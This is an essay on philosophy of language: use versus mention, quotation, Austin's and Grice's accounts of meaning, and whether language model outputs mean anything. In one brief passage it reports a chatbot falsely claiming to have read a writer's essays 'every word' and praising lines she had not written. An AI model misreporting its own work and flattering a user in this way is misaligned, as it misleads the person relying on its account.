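# Using a word, mentioning it and repeating it: when does a speaker mean the words it produces?

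## Using a word, mentioning it and merely producing it

In philosophy of language, to use a word is to speak with it about something, and to mention a word is to speak about the word itself. Someone who says "Boston is populous" uses "Boston" to talk about a city in Massachusetts. Someone who says "'Boston' has six letters" mentions the word to talk about its spelling. A parrot that squawks "Boston" because it has often heard the sound seems to do neither, since it isn't saying anything about the city or the word.

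Philosophers disagree about what would have to be true of the parrot, its surroundings or its past for it to mean the word. Some look for an intention in the speaker. Others look to the history through which a word reached its present users, to the reasoning a speaker can do with it, or to the interpretation that makes best sense of the speaker's behaviour. The familiar test cases are animals, children, actors and people who recite formulas in languages they do not know. Language models, computer systems that learn to predict text and so produce fluent sentences on request, are a new and rather pressing case.

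A few distinctions clear up part of the disagreement. One is between two senses of "word", which the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called "type" and "token" in 1906. A type is a word as a repeatable item, and a token is one particular occurrence of it, in ink or in sound. The line "a rose is a rose is a rose" contains three types ("a", "rose" and "is") and eight tokens. "'Boston' has six letters" is a remark about the type, whereas a printer who complains that the second "Boston" on the page has smudged is talking about a token.

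### What quotation does

Confusing use with mention leads to bad arguments. A classic example involves the Roman orator Cicero, who is also known as Tully. Both names refer to the same man, so whatever is true of Cicero is true of Tully. If Cicero was a consul, so was Tully. But swapping the names in the true sentence "'Cicero' has six letters" gives "'Tully' has six letters", which is false. The swap fails here because the sentence is about the name 'Cicero' rather than the man, and 'Tully' is a different name.

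Quine calls this an abuse of quotation in *Mathematical Logic*, where he is concerned with a less trivial question in logic, whether "implies" is a connective like "and", which builds one statement out of two others. Suppose someone writes that "Jones is away" implies "Smith is ill". On Quine's view, the sentence names two statements and reports a relation between them. The quoted statements are no more parts of it than Cicero is part of a sentence about spelling. If they were parts, he points out, rhyming would raise the same problem as implying, since one can also report that one statement rhymes with another.

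Quotation marks prevent such errors, at least in writing, but how they do so is unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) reports that the field has no consensus.

One account treats a quotation, including its marks, as a name for the expression inside, which has no meaning of its own there. On this view, "Cicero" occurs in the quotation only as "let" occurs in "letters". Quine and the Polish logician Alfred Tarski both describe the idea, though scholars dispute whether either held it. It explains why the Tully swap fails, since the quotation contains no name of Cicero to swap. But it makes the link between a word and its quotation an accident of spelling. Davidson (1979), in *Quotation*, objected that quotations would then have no more in common with one another than names that begin and end with "a", such as "Atlanta" and "Alabama". A reader who has never seen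 a foreign symbol can also understand a quotation of it immediately, and nobody learns an unfamiliar name that way. This objection long seemed fatal, but Mario Gómez-Torrente has since answered that some names do follow a rule. A visitor who has never heard of East 6th Street, for example, knows roughly where to look for it.

Davidson's own proposal is that quotation marks point to the ink between them. They are equivalent to the phrase "the expression a token of which is here", so "'Boston' has six letters" becomes, in effect, "Boston. The word of which that is a token has six letters." As far as meaning goes, the displayed token is outside the sentence, just as a fish is when an angler holds it up and says "I caught this fish today." The proposal handles new symbols and foreign alphabets easily, since one can point at anything. But as Jonathan Bennett noted, any token has countless features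 (its size, its typeface, its letters) and belongs to countless kinds, so pointing at it leaves open which kind the speaker has in mind.

According to a third family of theories, a word can refer to itself without anything pointing to it. A man can say "My name is Donald" aloud without making air quotes, and nobody takes him to be claiming that a human being is a name. Corey Washington and Paul Saka both conclude that speakers can use a word either with its ordinary reference or to refer to itself, and that quotation marks mainly show which use is intended. Saka even holds that "Cats is a noun" is true and grammatical without quotation marks around "Cats". The drawback is that much depends on what the speaker intends, and critics ask what stops a speaker from making a quotation refer to almost anything.

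These theories differ over whether a quoted word keeps any of its meaning while it sits between the marks. One kind of sentence puts that question to all of them. Davidson built it from a phrase of Quine's:

> Quine says that quotation "has a certain anomalous feature".

In the sentence 'Quine says that quotation "has a certain anomalous feature"', the writer mentions the quoted words by marking them as Quine's. The writer also uses them. If he only mentioned them, the quotation would be just a label for a string of words, and the sentence would be as ungrammatical as "Quine says that quotation Ted". Davidson noticed this after trying for a couple of years to keep single quotation marks for words he mentioned and double ones for words he used but wanted to distance himself from. He saw that he was both using and mentioning the words in double marks. His solution is that the same token can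 help make the statement and also be something the writer points at. The sentence then claims that, according to Quine, quotation has a certain anomalous feature, and that Quine put it in words like these.

So use and mention do not exclude each other. *Uses of Mention* (1999), a Harvard dissertation, traces the contrary assumption to the logicians Frege and Russell, and argues that speakers routinely do both at once. Newspapers do this when they quote part of a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a report in which Alan Greenspan says that an agreement has proved "quite a surprise to both of us". Here "us" refers to Greenspan and the man he agreed with, not to the journalist. A writer can likewise report that George W. Bush complained of opponents who "misunderestimated" him, even though the word is not in her own vocabulary. In these cases the writer knowingly uses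 words with the meaning they had when the original speaker said them.

### Producing a word while neither using nor mentioning it

Use and mention do not cover everything that can be done with a word. The parrot's "Boston" is not even a sort of quotation of its owner, because mentioning a word requires understanding. A person who mentions a word singles it out and has something to say about it, such as that it has six letters, that Quine wrote it, or that one should not say it in front of the children. On Davidson's theory, mention involves pointing, and a sound does not point at itself. In a passage that Cappelen, Lepore and McKeever (2023) reproduce in *Notes to Quotation*, Saka distinguishes use from mention by the speaker's intentions, and treats the difference between a quotation and any other expression as a matter of grammar.

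Keeping those two distinctions separate helps when considering machines. A photocopier can produce a sheet that reads "'Boston' has six letters". The sheet contains a quotation, but the photocopier has not mentioned the word "Boston".

Unlike some other theories of quotation, the simplest one has no condition about what anyone intends. Its only rule is that an expression between quotation marks denotes that expression. It doesn't seem to follow that whatever prints the marks has mentioned the word. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, even this theory presupposes an intention to speak English, and a photocopier has no intentions. The rule may well make the printed sentence about a word, but whether the copier has said anything about that word is a separate question.

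A parrot can, however, produce a word that somebody else then mentions. Davidson observes that a person who hears a remark and replies "Truer words were never spoke" refers to words that another speaker has just produced. A parrot's owner can do the same by saying, after the squawk, "That's the only word he knows." The owner mentions the word by pointing to the token the bird produced. What the bird did can be called mere production, which is making the sound or shape of a word without using or mentioning it.

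In *How to Do Things with Words*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguishes such cases more finely by dividing the act of saying something into three layers. In the phonetic act, a speaker makes certain noises. In the phatic act, the speaker utters them as words that belong to a vocabulary and fit a grammar. In the rhetic act, the speaker uses those words with a more or less definite sense and reference, to convey something about a particular thing. Each later act requires the earlier ones, which can occur without it. A monkey that makes a noise indistinguishable from "go" has performed only a phonetic act. A person who reads out a Latin sentence without knowing what it means has performed a phatic act but not a rhetic one. Austin puts in the same class someone who repeats another person's remark or mumbles a sentence over.

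He also offers a test based on how people report speech. Direct quotation reports the phatic act (he said "I shall be there"), while indirect speech reports the rhetic act (he said he would be there). Suppose a schoolgirl who knows no Latin reads aloud the opening of Caesar's *Gallic War*. One can quote her directly, but it sounds wrong, or at least generous, to report that she said that Gaul has three parts.

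Mere production covers at least two different conditions. The schoolgirl knows that she is uttering words and could ask what they mean or look them up, while the monkey can do none of this. Austin's definition marks the difference with the phrase "as belonging to", but he gives his verdict on the monkey without saying what it lacks. The missing thing might be a language, a history of having picked the noise up from speakers, or an intention to produce a word. This makes the parrot a harder case than the monkey, because its noise is a copy of a word. Imitation alone does not settle the matter either way, since Austin held that anyone can mimic a phatic act in full, including the intonation and the shrug.

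He also rightly warned that "use" is a hopelessly wide word, no better in that respect than "meaning". From here on, to use an expression is to employ it with its meaning, usually to speak about something other than the expression itself.

### Using words without asserting anything

A speaker can use words in this sense without claiming that anything is so. Someone who says "If it rains, the match is off" uses the words "it rains", with their ordinary meaning, to talk about the weather, but she does not assert that it is raining or will rain. To assert something is to put it forward as true and so become answerable for it. She is answerable only for the connection between rain and the match, so she has not made a false forecast if the day stays dry.

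The words "it rains" mean the same thing whether or not the speaker asserts them. This can be seen in the argument "If it rains, the match is off; it rains; so the match is off." The speaker asserts "it rains" in the second step but not in the first. The argument is valid, and its conclusion follows only if the words have the same meaning in both steps.

Austin makes a related point when he distinguishes meaning from what he calls force. If someone says "It is going to charge," a listener may know exactly which animal the speaker means and what it is about to do, but not whether the speaker is giving a warning or making a calm observation. The same goes for questions, suppositions, textbook examples and lines in a poem. Austin remarks that Walt Whitman does not seriously incite the eagle of liberty to soar. The words "eagle" and "soar" still keep their meanings in the poem.

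Someone who says that a child, an actor or a machine "doesn't mean what it says" may be claiming that the words have no meaning as produced, that the producer puts nothing forward as true, or that the producer is insincere. Only the first claim, if true, would show that the producer has failed to use the words at all.

### Four questions about one sentence

We can ask four questions about anything that appears to be language, and answering one does not generally answer the others. Is it a token of the word or sentence, or does it merely have the same shape? Does it carry the word's meaning, that is, does it express something on this occasion, whatever its producer had in mind? Does the producer mean something by it? Does the producer believe or intend what it expresses?

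The sentence "The river is rising" could come from five different producers. A lock-keeper who has just read the gauge says it to a neighbour. A proofreader writes in a margin that "The river is rising" needs a full stop. An actor says it as his line in a play. The lock-keeper's parrot squawks it, having learned only the sound. An ant crawling over sand happens to leave a track that looks like these four words. The ant is adapted from a thought experiment by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which the track looks like a recognisable figure.

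| Producer | A token of the sentence? | Carries its meaning? | Does the producer mean something by it? | Believes or intends what it says? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-keeper | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Proofreader | yes | disputed | yes, about the sentence | left open |
| Actor | yes | yes | disputed | left open |
| Parrot | disputed | disputed | no | no |
| Ant | disputed | disputed | no | no |

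The lock-keeper's row is the ordinary case. If he lies, knowing that the water is falling but wanting his neighbour out of the house, the answer about belief changes and the other three stay the same.

The proofreader means something by his note, but it concerns punctuation. Whether the words in his margin carry their usual meaning depends on the theory of quotation. Davidson treats quoted words as semantically inert, an object on display. Others hold that quoted words refer to themselves, and so not to any river. The proofreader may live by the river and know that it is rising, but his note doesn't show whether he believes it, and neither do the actor's lines show what the actor believes.

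An actor's audience understands his line, as it must for the play to work, but whether he means the line is disputed. On Paul Grice's analysis, a speaker means something by intending to affect an audience through its recognition of that intention. If the line is about a river, it is not obvious that the actor intends his audience to believe anything about a river. One could answer that he means the line within the pretence. Austin set aside acting and recitation, along with fiction and poetry, as cases to bear in mind without always mentioning them.

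With the parrot, it is unclear whether the sentence has been produced at all. Davidson treats an expression as an abstract shape, and by that standard the squawk is as good a token as the lock-keeper's report. By the standard Austin applied to the monkey, it may be no token. Whether the squawk carries the sentence's meaning is a separate dispute. If words get their meanings from a shared language and its history, the parrot might count as saying, falsely on most days, that the river is rising, because it got the sound from people who were saying that. If words have meaning only when the speaker has something to say, the squawk means nothing. Both negative answers concern this parrot, which makes the sound whatever the river is doing. A bird that made it when the river rose and at no other time would need separate consideration.

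The ant's track has a similar form to the parrot's squawk but a different history. The parrot copied a speaker's words, while the ant copied nothing. Neither animal means to say anything about rivers, so anyone who thinks that the squawk has meaning and the track has none must be relying on this difference in history. Anyone who thinks that form alone is enough has to accept the track as a sentence too, and presumably also any marks of the right shape that wind and water happen to leave.

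### How a language model produces text

To place a language model among these cases, we need to know roughly how it produces a sentence. The system first cuts text into pieces drawn from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A common word is often one piece, while a rare word may take several. Engineers call these pieces "tokens", but this report uses "pieces" because Peirce used "token" in a different sense. Each piece has a number, which the model converts into a long row of further numbers that it can do arithmetic on.

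The arithmetic runs through a network with a great many adjustable values, the weights. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every piece on the list. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities: if piece *i* has score *zᵢ*, then

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*),

where the sum runs over the whole list, so that the probabilities add up to one. After "The river is", the model might give "rising" a probability of 0.1, "wide" somewhat more and "arithmetic" next to nothing.

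Training starts with random weights. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. At each point, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. If that piece was "rising" and the model had given it a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3; at 0.5 it would have been about 0.7. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Over very many repetitions, the model learns to predict text well, which requires it to learn spelling, grammar and a great deal about whatever the text describes.

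A model at this stage continues text of any kind. To make it an assistant, developers train it further on sample conversations that contain the kind of answers they want. They also have it produce its own answers, which are scored by people, other models or automatic checks, such as whether a sum is correct. They then adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. This later training changes the goal from matching what people wrote to producing what scores well, but the network still works by assigning probabilities to the next piece of text.

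To produce a sentence, the system draws one piece at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a special piece that marks the end. Before converting the scores to probabilities, the system divides them by a setting called temperature. At a low temperature it draws the most likely piece nearly every time, and at a high temperature its choices vary more. Many current assistants use the same loop to write out long working before they answer, and some can send requests to other programs, such as a search engine, whose results come back to the model as more text.

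"Boston" may reach the network as a single number, in which case the input doesn't contain its six letters. A model that counts them correctly must have learned the spelling from training, just as it learned that the city is populous. The system also has no separate step for quoting. It draws the next piece of text in the same way whether it is producing a flood report, a line for a character in a play or a remark about how to spell a word.

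## The view that words need a speaker's intention

A lock-keeper who tells his neighbour that the river is rising may choose his words for the meaning they already have. Many philosophers think that the meaning also depends on the speaker, and that the words have a literal meaning on that occasion only because he produced them with suitable intentions. If that is right, a language model needs intentions of some kind before it can produce a meaningful sentence.

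### What it takes for a speaker to mean something

The view grew out of an analysis of what speakers mean. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, begins with two ways in which a thing can mean something. Spots are a symptom, and if they mean measles, the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus bell are a message, and they can mean that the bus is full even if there are empty seats, because the conductor may have made a mistake. We can also ask what the conductor meant by the rings.

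Learned association is not enough to make something a message. People who see a man put on a tail coat may have learned to infer that he is going to a dance, but putting on the coat doesn't mean "I am going to a dance". Grice instead explains meaning by what the producer intends, adding one intention at a time until he has ruled out the counterexamples.

Suppose a man leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B. He intends to produce a belief, but we wouldn't say he meant by the handkerchief that B was the murderer, because he is hiding his intention. So perhaps the intention must be open. Herod's is open when he presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants her to believe it. But he still isn't telling her that John is dead, because the head would convince her whatever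 she thought he intended.

On the analysis Grice arrives at, a speaker means by an utterance that something is so if, roughly, the speaker intends

1. that an audience should believe it,
2. that the audience should recognise this intention, and
3. that recognising it should help to bring the audience to believe it.

A drawing can meet all three conditions where a photograph fails the third. If someone shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X, the photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he had come across it by accident. If the same person draws the scene and shows him the drawing, it will persuade Mr X only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him, since it might otherwise be a doodle. The person therefore means something by the drawing but not by the photograph.

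Grice then extends the formula to orders and requests, where the intended effect is an action. He requires that the audience have some control over the effect, so that recognising the intention gives them a reason to respond and doesn't merely cause the response. For example, a special grunt would mean nothing if a man blushed automatically whenever he recognised it.

Grice thought that speakers rarely formulate such intentions, and denied that he was "peopling all our talking life with armies of complicated psychological occurrences". He thought we presume that a speaker intends what people normally convey by the words, unless we have good reason to think otherwise.

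### From what speakers mean to what their words mean

Grice also thought that the general meaning of a sign depends on what its users mean by it on particular occasions. As a "first shot", he suggested that the general meaning is a matter of what people, vaguely, intend to bring about with the sign. This seems to allow a sentence to have meaning even when its producer means nothing by it, since other people's intentions could supply the meaning. His example of a traffic light is somewhat similar. A change to red means that the traffic is to stop, although it would be odd to say that somebody at the town hall meant this by that particular change.

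Later philosophers were stricter, tying the speaker's intention to each word. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, trace this development but reject its conclusion. Their first example is the sentence "He noticed a weird racket in the closet." English has two words spelled "racket", one for a noise and one for a piece of sports equipment. David Kaplan held that the speaker's intention determines which of the two the speaker has produced. Saul Kripke held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he got it from. Stephen Neale and Stephen Schiffer argue that intending a word to refer to something is itself an intention of Grice's kind, directed at an audience. Together, these claims imply that without the right intentions there is no fact about which words someone has produced, let alone what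 those words mean.

### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) apply this reasoning to machines in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Their argument has two premises.

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if certain intentions, and some related beliefs, lie behind its production.
2. Language models do not have these intentions and beliefs.
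3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

On this view, if a chatbot produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence on the screen is neither true nor false. This is a stronger claim than that the chatbot doesn't mean what it says.

Most of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples involve a speaker called Sita. She says "A bat is stuck in the window," which could mean the flying mammal or a cricket bat. Suppose Sita thinks she sees the animal, but everyone else in the room can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to have said that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that her statement is false, which suggests that her intention fixed the meaning of "bat" even though every listener had good reason to interpret her differently. They add that if Sita could see only that the thing was one sort of bat or the other, it would be very strange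 for her to say simply that a bat was stuck in the window.

Many sentences leave something open in this way. "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" doesn't specify who had the briefcase. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a boy of 130 cm if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the speaker's intention decides what she has said in each case, so a model with no intentions would have said nothing in particular.

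But this argument might not apply to words that have only one meaning. The example "There is something in the boot" is meant to extend it to them. In Canadian English a boot is footwear, while in British English it can also be the luggage space of a car, so Sita's intention is needed to determine which variety of English she is speaking. Her intention is not enough on its own, however, because the conventions of the people she is talking to limit what she can mean. If she says the sentence to Canadians in Toronto, she cannot mean the back of a car, because she has no grounds for expecting them to recognise that she does.

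Hattiangadi and Schoubye then generalise from "boot" to every word. As a sound or a row of letters, a word has no meaning in itself, and it could mean different things in infinitely many possible languages. Conventions select one meaning, but they are arbitrary and vary with time and place, as "awful" and "bully" show. So even a word with a single meaning in English has that meaning on a given occasion only if something connects its producer to the conventions of English rather than those of another possible language. They say that for an ordinary speaker this connection consists of beliefs about what the word means and how others will understand it, together with an intention to say something.

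The step from "boot" to all words is the most doubtful part of the argument. Something must plausibly connect the producer to English, but it doesn't follow that the connection must be the producer's own intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow an exception for photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because Carson had intentions when she wrote the book and the machine preserved her text. So the premise must be loosened to let the intentions belong to someone earlier, provided that the process in between preserves the meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that training a language model is such a process.

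### Implicit intentions

An obvious objection is that this view makes speech too intellectual. Most competent speakers can't state the conventions of their language, and a young child may use a word well without the concept of a convention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the necessary attitudes can be implicit. An explicit belief is a thought made up of concepts, which its owner could in principle put into words. An implicit belief consists in how a person's mind is organised, and shows only in what she does. Sita understands both meanings of "bat", so she has a concept of the animal and a concept of the equipment, both linked to the same sound. These links are her implicit beliefs about what the word means. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window," she implicitly intends to say that the animal is stuck there, even if she isn't thinking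 about her audience or about English.

This reply makes the theory more believable when applied to children, but it also lowers the standard a machine has to meet, because an implicit intention of this kind is far simpler than Grice's three-part one. It requires internal states that stand for bats and the right causal route from those states to the word. Whether a language model has anything like this depends on what happens inside the network, so the claim that machines don't make plans doesn't settle the question.

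Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer several reasons for thinking that models fall short. The pieces a system cuts text into often don't match units of meaning. The same type of network can learn from images, proteins or brain scans, so nothing indicates to it that the numbers it receives stand for words. The model is trained to predict, and if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which pieces tend to follow which. They also compare how Sita and a model answer a question about getting from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita remembers a subway line and a station and then finds words for them, whereas a model, they say, has only memories of sequences.

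The fact that a network starts with numbers is one of the weaker reasons. Speech doesn't arrive divided into words. As Stone and Stojnić point out, the same stream of sound can be "I want a racket" or "I want to rack it", and a listener has to work out which. Nerve signals aren't labelled as language either. If people can recover words and meanings from unlabelled signals, starting with numbers doesn't show that a network cannot. The obstacle would have to be something about what the network does with those numbers.

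### Ersatz meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a version of the ant in the sand to explain why the outputs seem so full of meaning, and are so useful, if they are meaningless. If Sita finds a track that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window," she will read it as a sentence, and will probably think of one sort of bat immediately. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker of English wrote it. If pressed, she will agree that the track means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call meaning that a reader supplies through this kind of pretence "ersatz" meaning.

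They claim that pretending can be a good way to learn things. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal that can fly. On their view, there is no fact about what "bat" means in this reply, so a reader who took it to mean the sports equipment would not have misunderstood anything. But on that interpretation the reply is obviously false, and she would learn nothing from it. Taking it to mean the animal gives her a relevant answer and a true belief. They do much the same in their own paper, which gives the average height of a five-year-old boy as 102 to 109 cm and cites ChatGPT.

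However, pretence can't fully explain why the outputs are useful. A reader who pretended that an ant had written a sentence about bats would have no reason to believe the sentence. A chatbot's sentence about bats is worth considering because of how the system works, including its training on text by people who knew about them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the chatbot is then like a thermometer, which gives reliable readings without telling anyone anything. They accept that if models make no assertions, people cannot learn from a model's testimony and must gain knowledge from the model in some other way, but they don't say how.

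Stone and Stojnić object that critics of chatbots also need the outputs to have meaning. They describe a conversation from 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It produced the sentence "I am actually reading them—every word" and praised lines that she had not written. The natural complaint is that the sentence was false, which requires it to have had a meaning. On the ersatz view, the complaint has to be that the sentence was false on the interpretation a reader would naturally pretend was correct. That is clumsy, as Stone and Stojnić say, but it is coherent, and we criticize misleading dials in a similar way.

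### The Chinese room and the octopus

Two older arguments are also meant to show that a system can produce fluent text while lacking something essential. They are about different things, and neither shows that the text itself is meaningless.

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to some researchers' claim that programs that answered questions about short stories literally understood the stories. Given a story about a man who storms out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger is burnt, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others, and they identify the symbols only by shape. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are stories and questions, or that the ones he returns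 are excellent answers. He also answers questions about stories in English. To people outside the room, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese.

Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, since he could run any program in this way and still understand nothing. The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including its rules and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can insist that he would then contain a second system that does understand Chinese. Searle finds this absurd, and the remaining disagreement is largely about whether he is right.

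The Chinese room is about whether the thing that produces the symbols understands them. It doesn't show that the sheets coming out of the room are meaningless, and most people picture them as perfectly good Chinese. Searle also meant his argument to apply to every possible program. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument depends on how language models represent and process text, so a discovery about how these models work internally could refute it without refuting Searle's.

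The other argument, from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), is that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate. Since people mostly communicate about things outside language, text alone leaves out one side of the relation. They illustrate this with an octopus that encounters language only as form. It may learn which words are used in similar ways, but it can't learn from this what words such as "rope" and "coconut" refer to.

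The octopus lacks contact with the world, so one could try to provide some, for example by showing it coconuts. The intention argument is harder to answer with more data, because even if Sita has seen plenty of bats of both kinds, her experience alone doesn't determine which kind she is talking about today. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that a person can refer to Aristotle without any contact with him, by relying on other speakers.

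Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, object to the sharp division between form and meaning. If text contained only form, they say, it would be surprising that a language model could recombine it into new and relevant answers. They think much of meaning lies in common patterns of use, which written text partly preserves. They still deny that the models understand anything. What looks to a reader like a living hand, they suggest, is an empty glove moved by electronics.

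In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two other colleagues gave the sceptical position its best-known name in a paper on "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They wrote that when only one side of a conversation means anything, the meaning a reader finds in the other side is an illusion that comes from the reader's own grasp of language. This is close to the idea of ersatz meaning, and the paper uses the phrase "ersatz fluency". The claim about illusion would apply equally to a system that never produced the same sentence twice, so it doesn't depend on models repeating what they have heard, as the word "parrot" suggests they do.

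### When words say what the speaker didn't mean

Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but they use an example of human speech to argue that words don't need such intentions to have meaning. Dr X wants a nurse to give Mary, who he thinks is in Room 9, her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, points at the room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But his watch stopped an hour ago, at four, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. So the nurse gives Jane the medication at seven. She can fairly say that she followed his instructions, because his words were about Jane and seven o'clock, although he had Mary and six o'clock in mind. If words had meaning only when they matched what the speaker wanted to communicate, he would have given no instruction.

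Defenders of the intention view have a good reply to this case. Dr X wanted to talk about Mary, but he also intended to talk about the patient in the room he was pointing at, because he thought this was Mary. Defenders can say that this second intention determines whom "she" refers to, so his words still depend on an intention of his, though not the one he cares about most. And since Dr X has intentions, his case can't show that the words of a producer with none would refer just as well.

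Slips of the tongue are harder to explain away. Suppose a quiz contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She has said something false and loses the point, even though she did not intend to use the word "rats." Stone and Stojnić explain such errors with psychological models of speech production, in which the concept of a cat activates the word "cat" and, more weakly, some related words. The speaker produces the most active word, which is occasionally the wrong one, and that word has its usual meaning.

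The contestant's case is awkward for Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of implicit intentions. They hold that what a speaker intends to say depends on the thought that leads her to speak, and the contestant was thinking about cats. They could reply that she had a general intention to speak English, and that in her mind the word "rats" is linked to rats. This seems right, but they would then have to give up the idea that she must intend to say the particular thing her words say.

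Stone and Stojnić suggest that a speaker has produced a given word if the process of speaking selected that word's entry from a stored vocabulary, and if the entry descends in the right way from earlier uses. On this account, what Sita said in the bat example was false because she selected the animal word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also conclude that it was false, so the example doesn't favor either theory, though it looked like the best evidence that words need intentions.

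Pronouns are a less clear case. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language, not the speaker's intentions, determine what a pronoun refers to. For example, people find "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" wrong, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", even when the speaker obviously meant Thatcher. However, Stone and Stojnić treat "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" as ambiguous between two structures, with "him" referring to Phil in one and Stanley in the other. Something has to settle which structure a speaker has produced, and the speaker's intention is still a natural candidate.

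### Does "bat" always have the same vector?

If using a word depends on selecting the right entry, a model can use "bat" for the animal only if its vocabulary somehow distinguishes that word from the one for the piece of equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that it doesn't, because "bat" gets the same vector, or row of numbers, in both cases. If so, nothing in the model could favour either meaning.

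This is true of the vector that enters the network, since the system looks it up in a fixed table. But the network then passes it through many layers, and each one changes it in the light of the surrounding text. The mechanism responsible is known as attention. In simplified form, a layer replaces the vector *xᵢ* at position *i* with

*xᵢ* + Σⱼ *aᵢⱼ* *V*(*xⱼ*),

where *j* runs over the text up to that point. *V* is an operation that the model learned in training, and the weights *aᵢⱼ*, which add up to one, reflect how relevant the piece at *j* is to the piece at *i*. After "The cricketer picked up his", the vector for "bat" takes in something from "cricketer". After "The cave was home to a", it takes in something from "cave". The two start out identical and soon differ.

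Training pushes the model to separate the different senses of a word. Stone and Stojnić describe how this would work for "racket". The model predicts the next word better if it makes words about sport more likely when "racket" occurs near "tennis" and "serve", and words about noise more likely when it occurs near "din" and "banging". Over many adjustments, the vectors for the two sorts of occurrence move in different directions. Stone and Stojnić cite studies from 2019 and 2021 as strong evidence that models do separate senses. Both studies examined BERT, an early model that doesn't hold conversations, but assistants also rely on attention, as BERT does.

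So the claim about a single vector does not show that models lack implicit attitudes. It also gives little support to the idea that nothing favours the animal sense of "bat" when a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals. The chatbot has processed the question before it produces "bat", and its internal state may well differ from the one that would have led to the same word in an answer about cricket. If the conversation gave no clue either way, there might be no fact about which kind of bat the word referred to, but the same would be true of Sita if she had no idea which kind she was talking about.

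Separating two senses of a word doesn't require knowing what either one refers to. Someone could sort sentences in an unknown language into two groups, according to the words that appear near a certain symbol, without learning that one group is about animals. A distinct vector for the animal sense also doesn't show that the system intends to inform anyone of anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument, which the correction doesn't affect. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language that has the same grammar as English but whose words mean wildly different things. If its members produced text with the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on that text would plausibly end up with the same weights and give the same outputs. It would also have the same two groups of vectors for "bat", though neither would have anything to do with bats. The network's internals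 alone therefore can't make its word "bat" refer to the animal. But actual models learned from people who were talking about bats, and some philosophers think this history can make a model's words refer to things even if the model has no intentions.

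## The view that words take their meaning from a shared history

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the English\* example to argue that a network's internals can't connect its words to things. This wouldn't trouble externalists in the philosophy of language, who think much the same is true of people. On their view, what a word refers to depends not only on what is in the speaker's head but also on her surroundings and the word's past. If they are right, a model's "bat" could refer to bats even if its internals don't connect the word to them.

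### Names, trees and water

Externalism replaced the natural idea that the name "Aristotle" refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about Aristotle. Kripke objected in *Naming and Necessity* that speakers often know too little for this to work. A man who has heard of Richard Feynman can talk about him without knowing anything that distinguishes him from other physicists. Kripke offered a rough alternative.

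1. Someone names an object, either by pointing at it or by describing it. Kripke calls this an initial "baptism".
2. Other people pick up the name from the first users and pass it on, link by link.
3. A speaker at the far end of the chain refers to the object that received the name at the start, whatever she believes about it.

The man refers to Feynman because he belongs to a community that passed the name to him. He doesn't have to decide privately whom he will mean by it.

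Putnam made a similar argument about words for kinds of thing. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, and have no beliefs that would separate the two. But if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech," she has said something false, so "beech" must refer to beeches when she says it. This is partly because the people she learned the word from used it for beeches, as did the people they learned it from. Putnam adds that ordinary speakers defer to experts, using "beech" for whatever kind of tree the experts call by that name.

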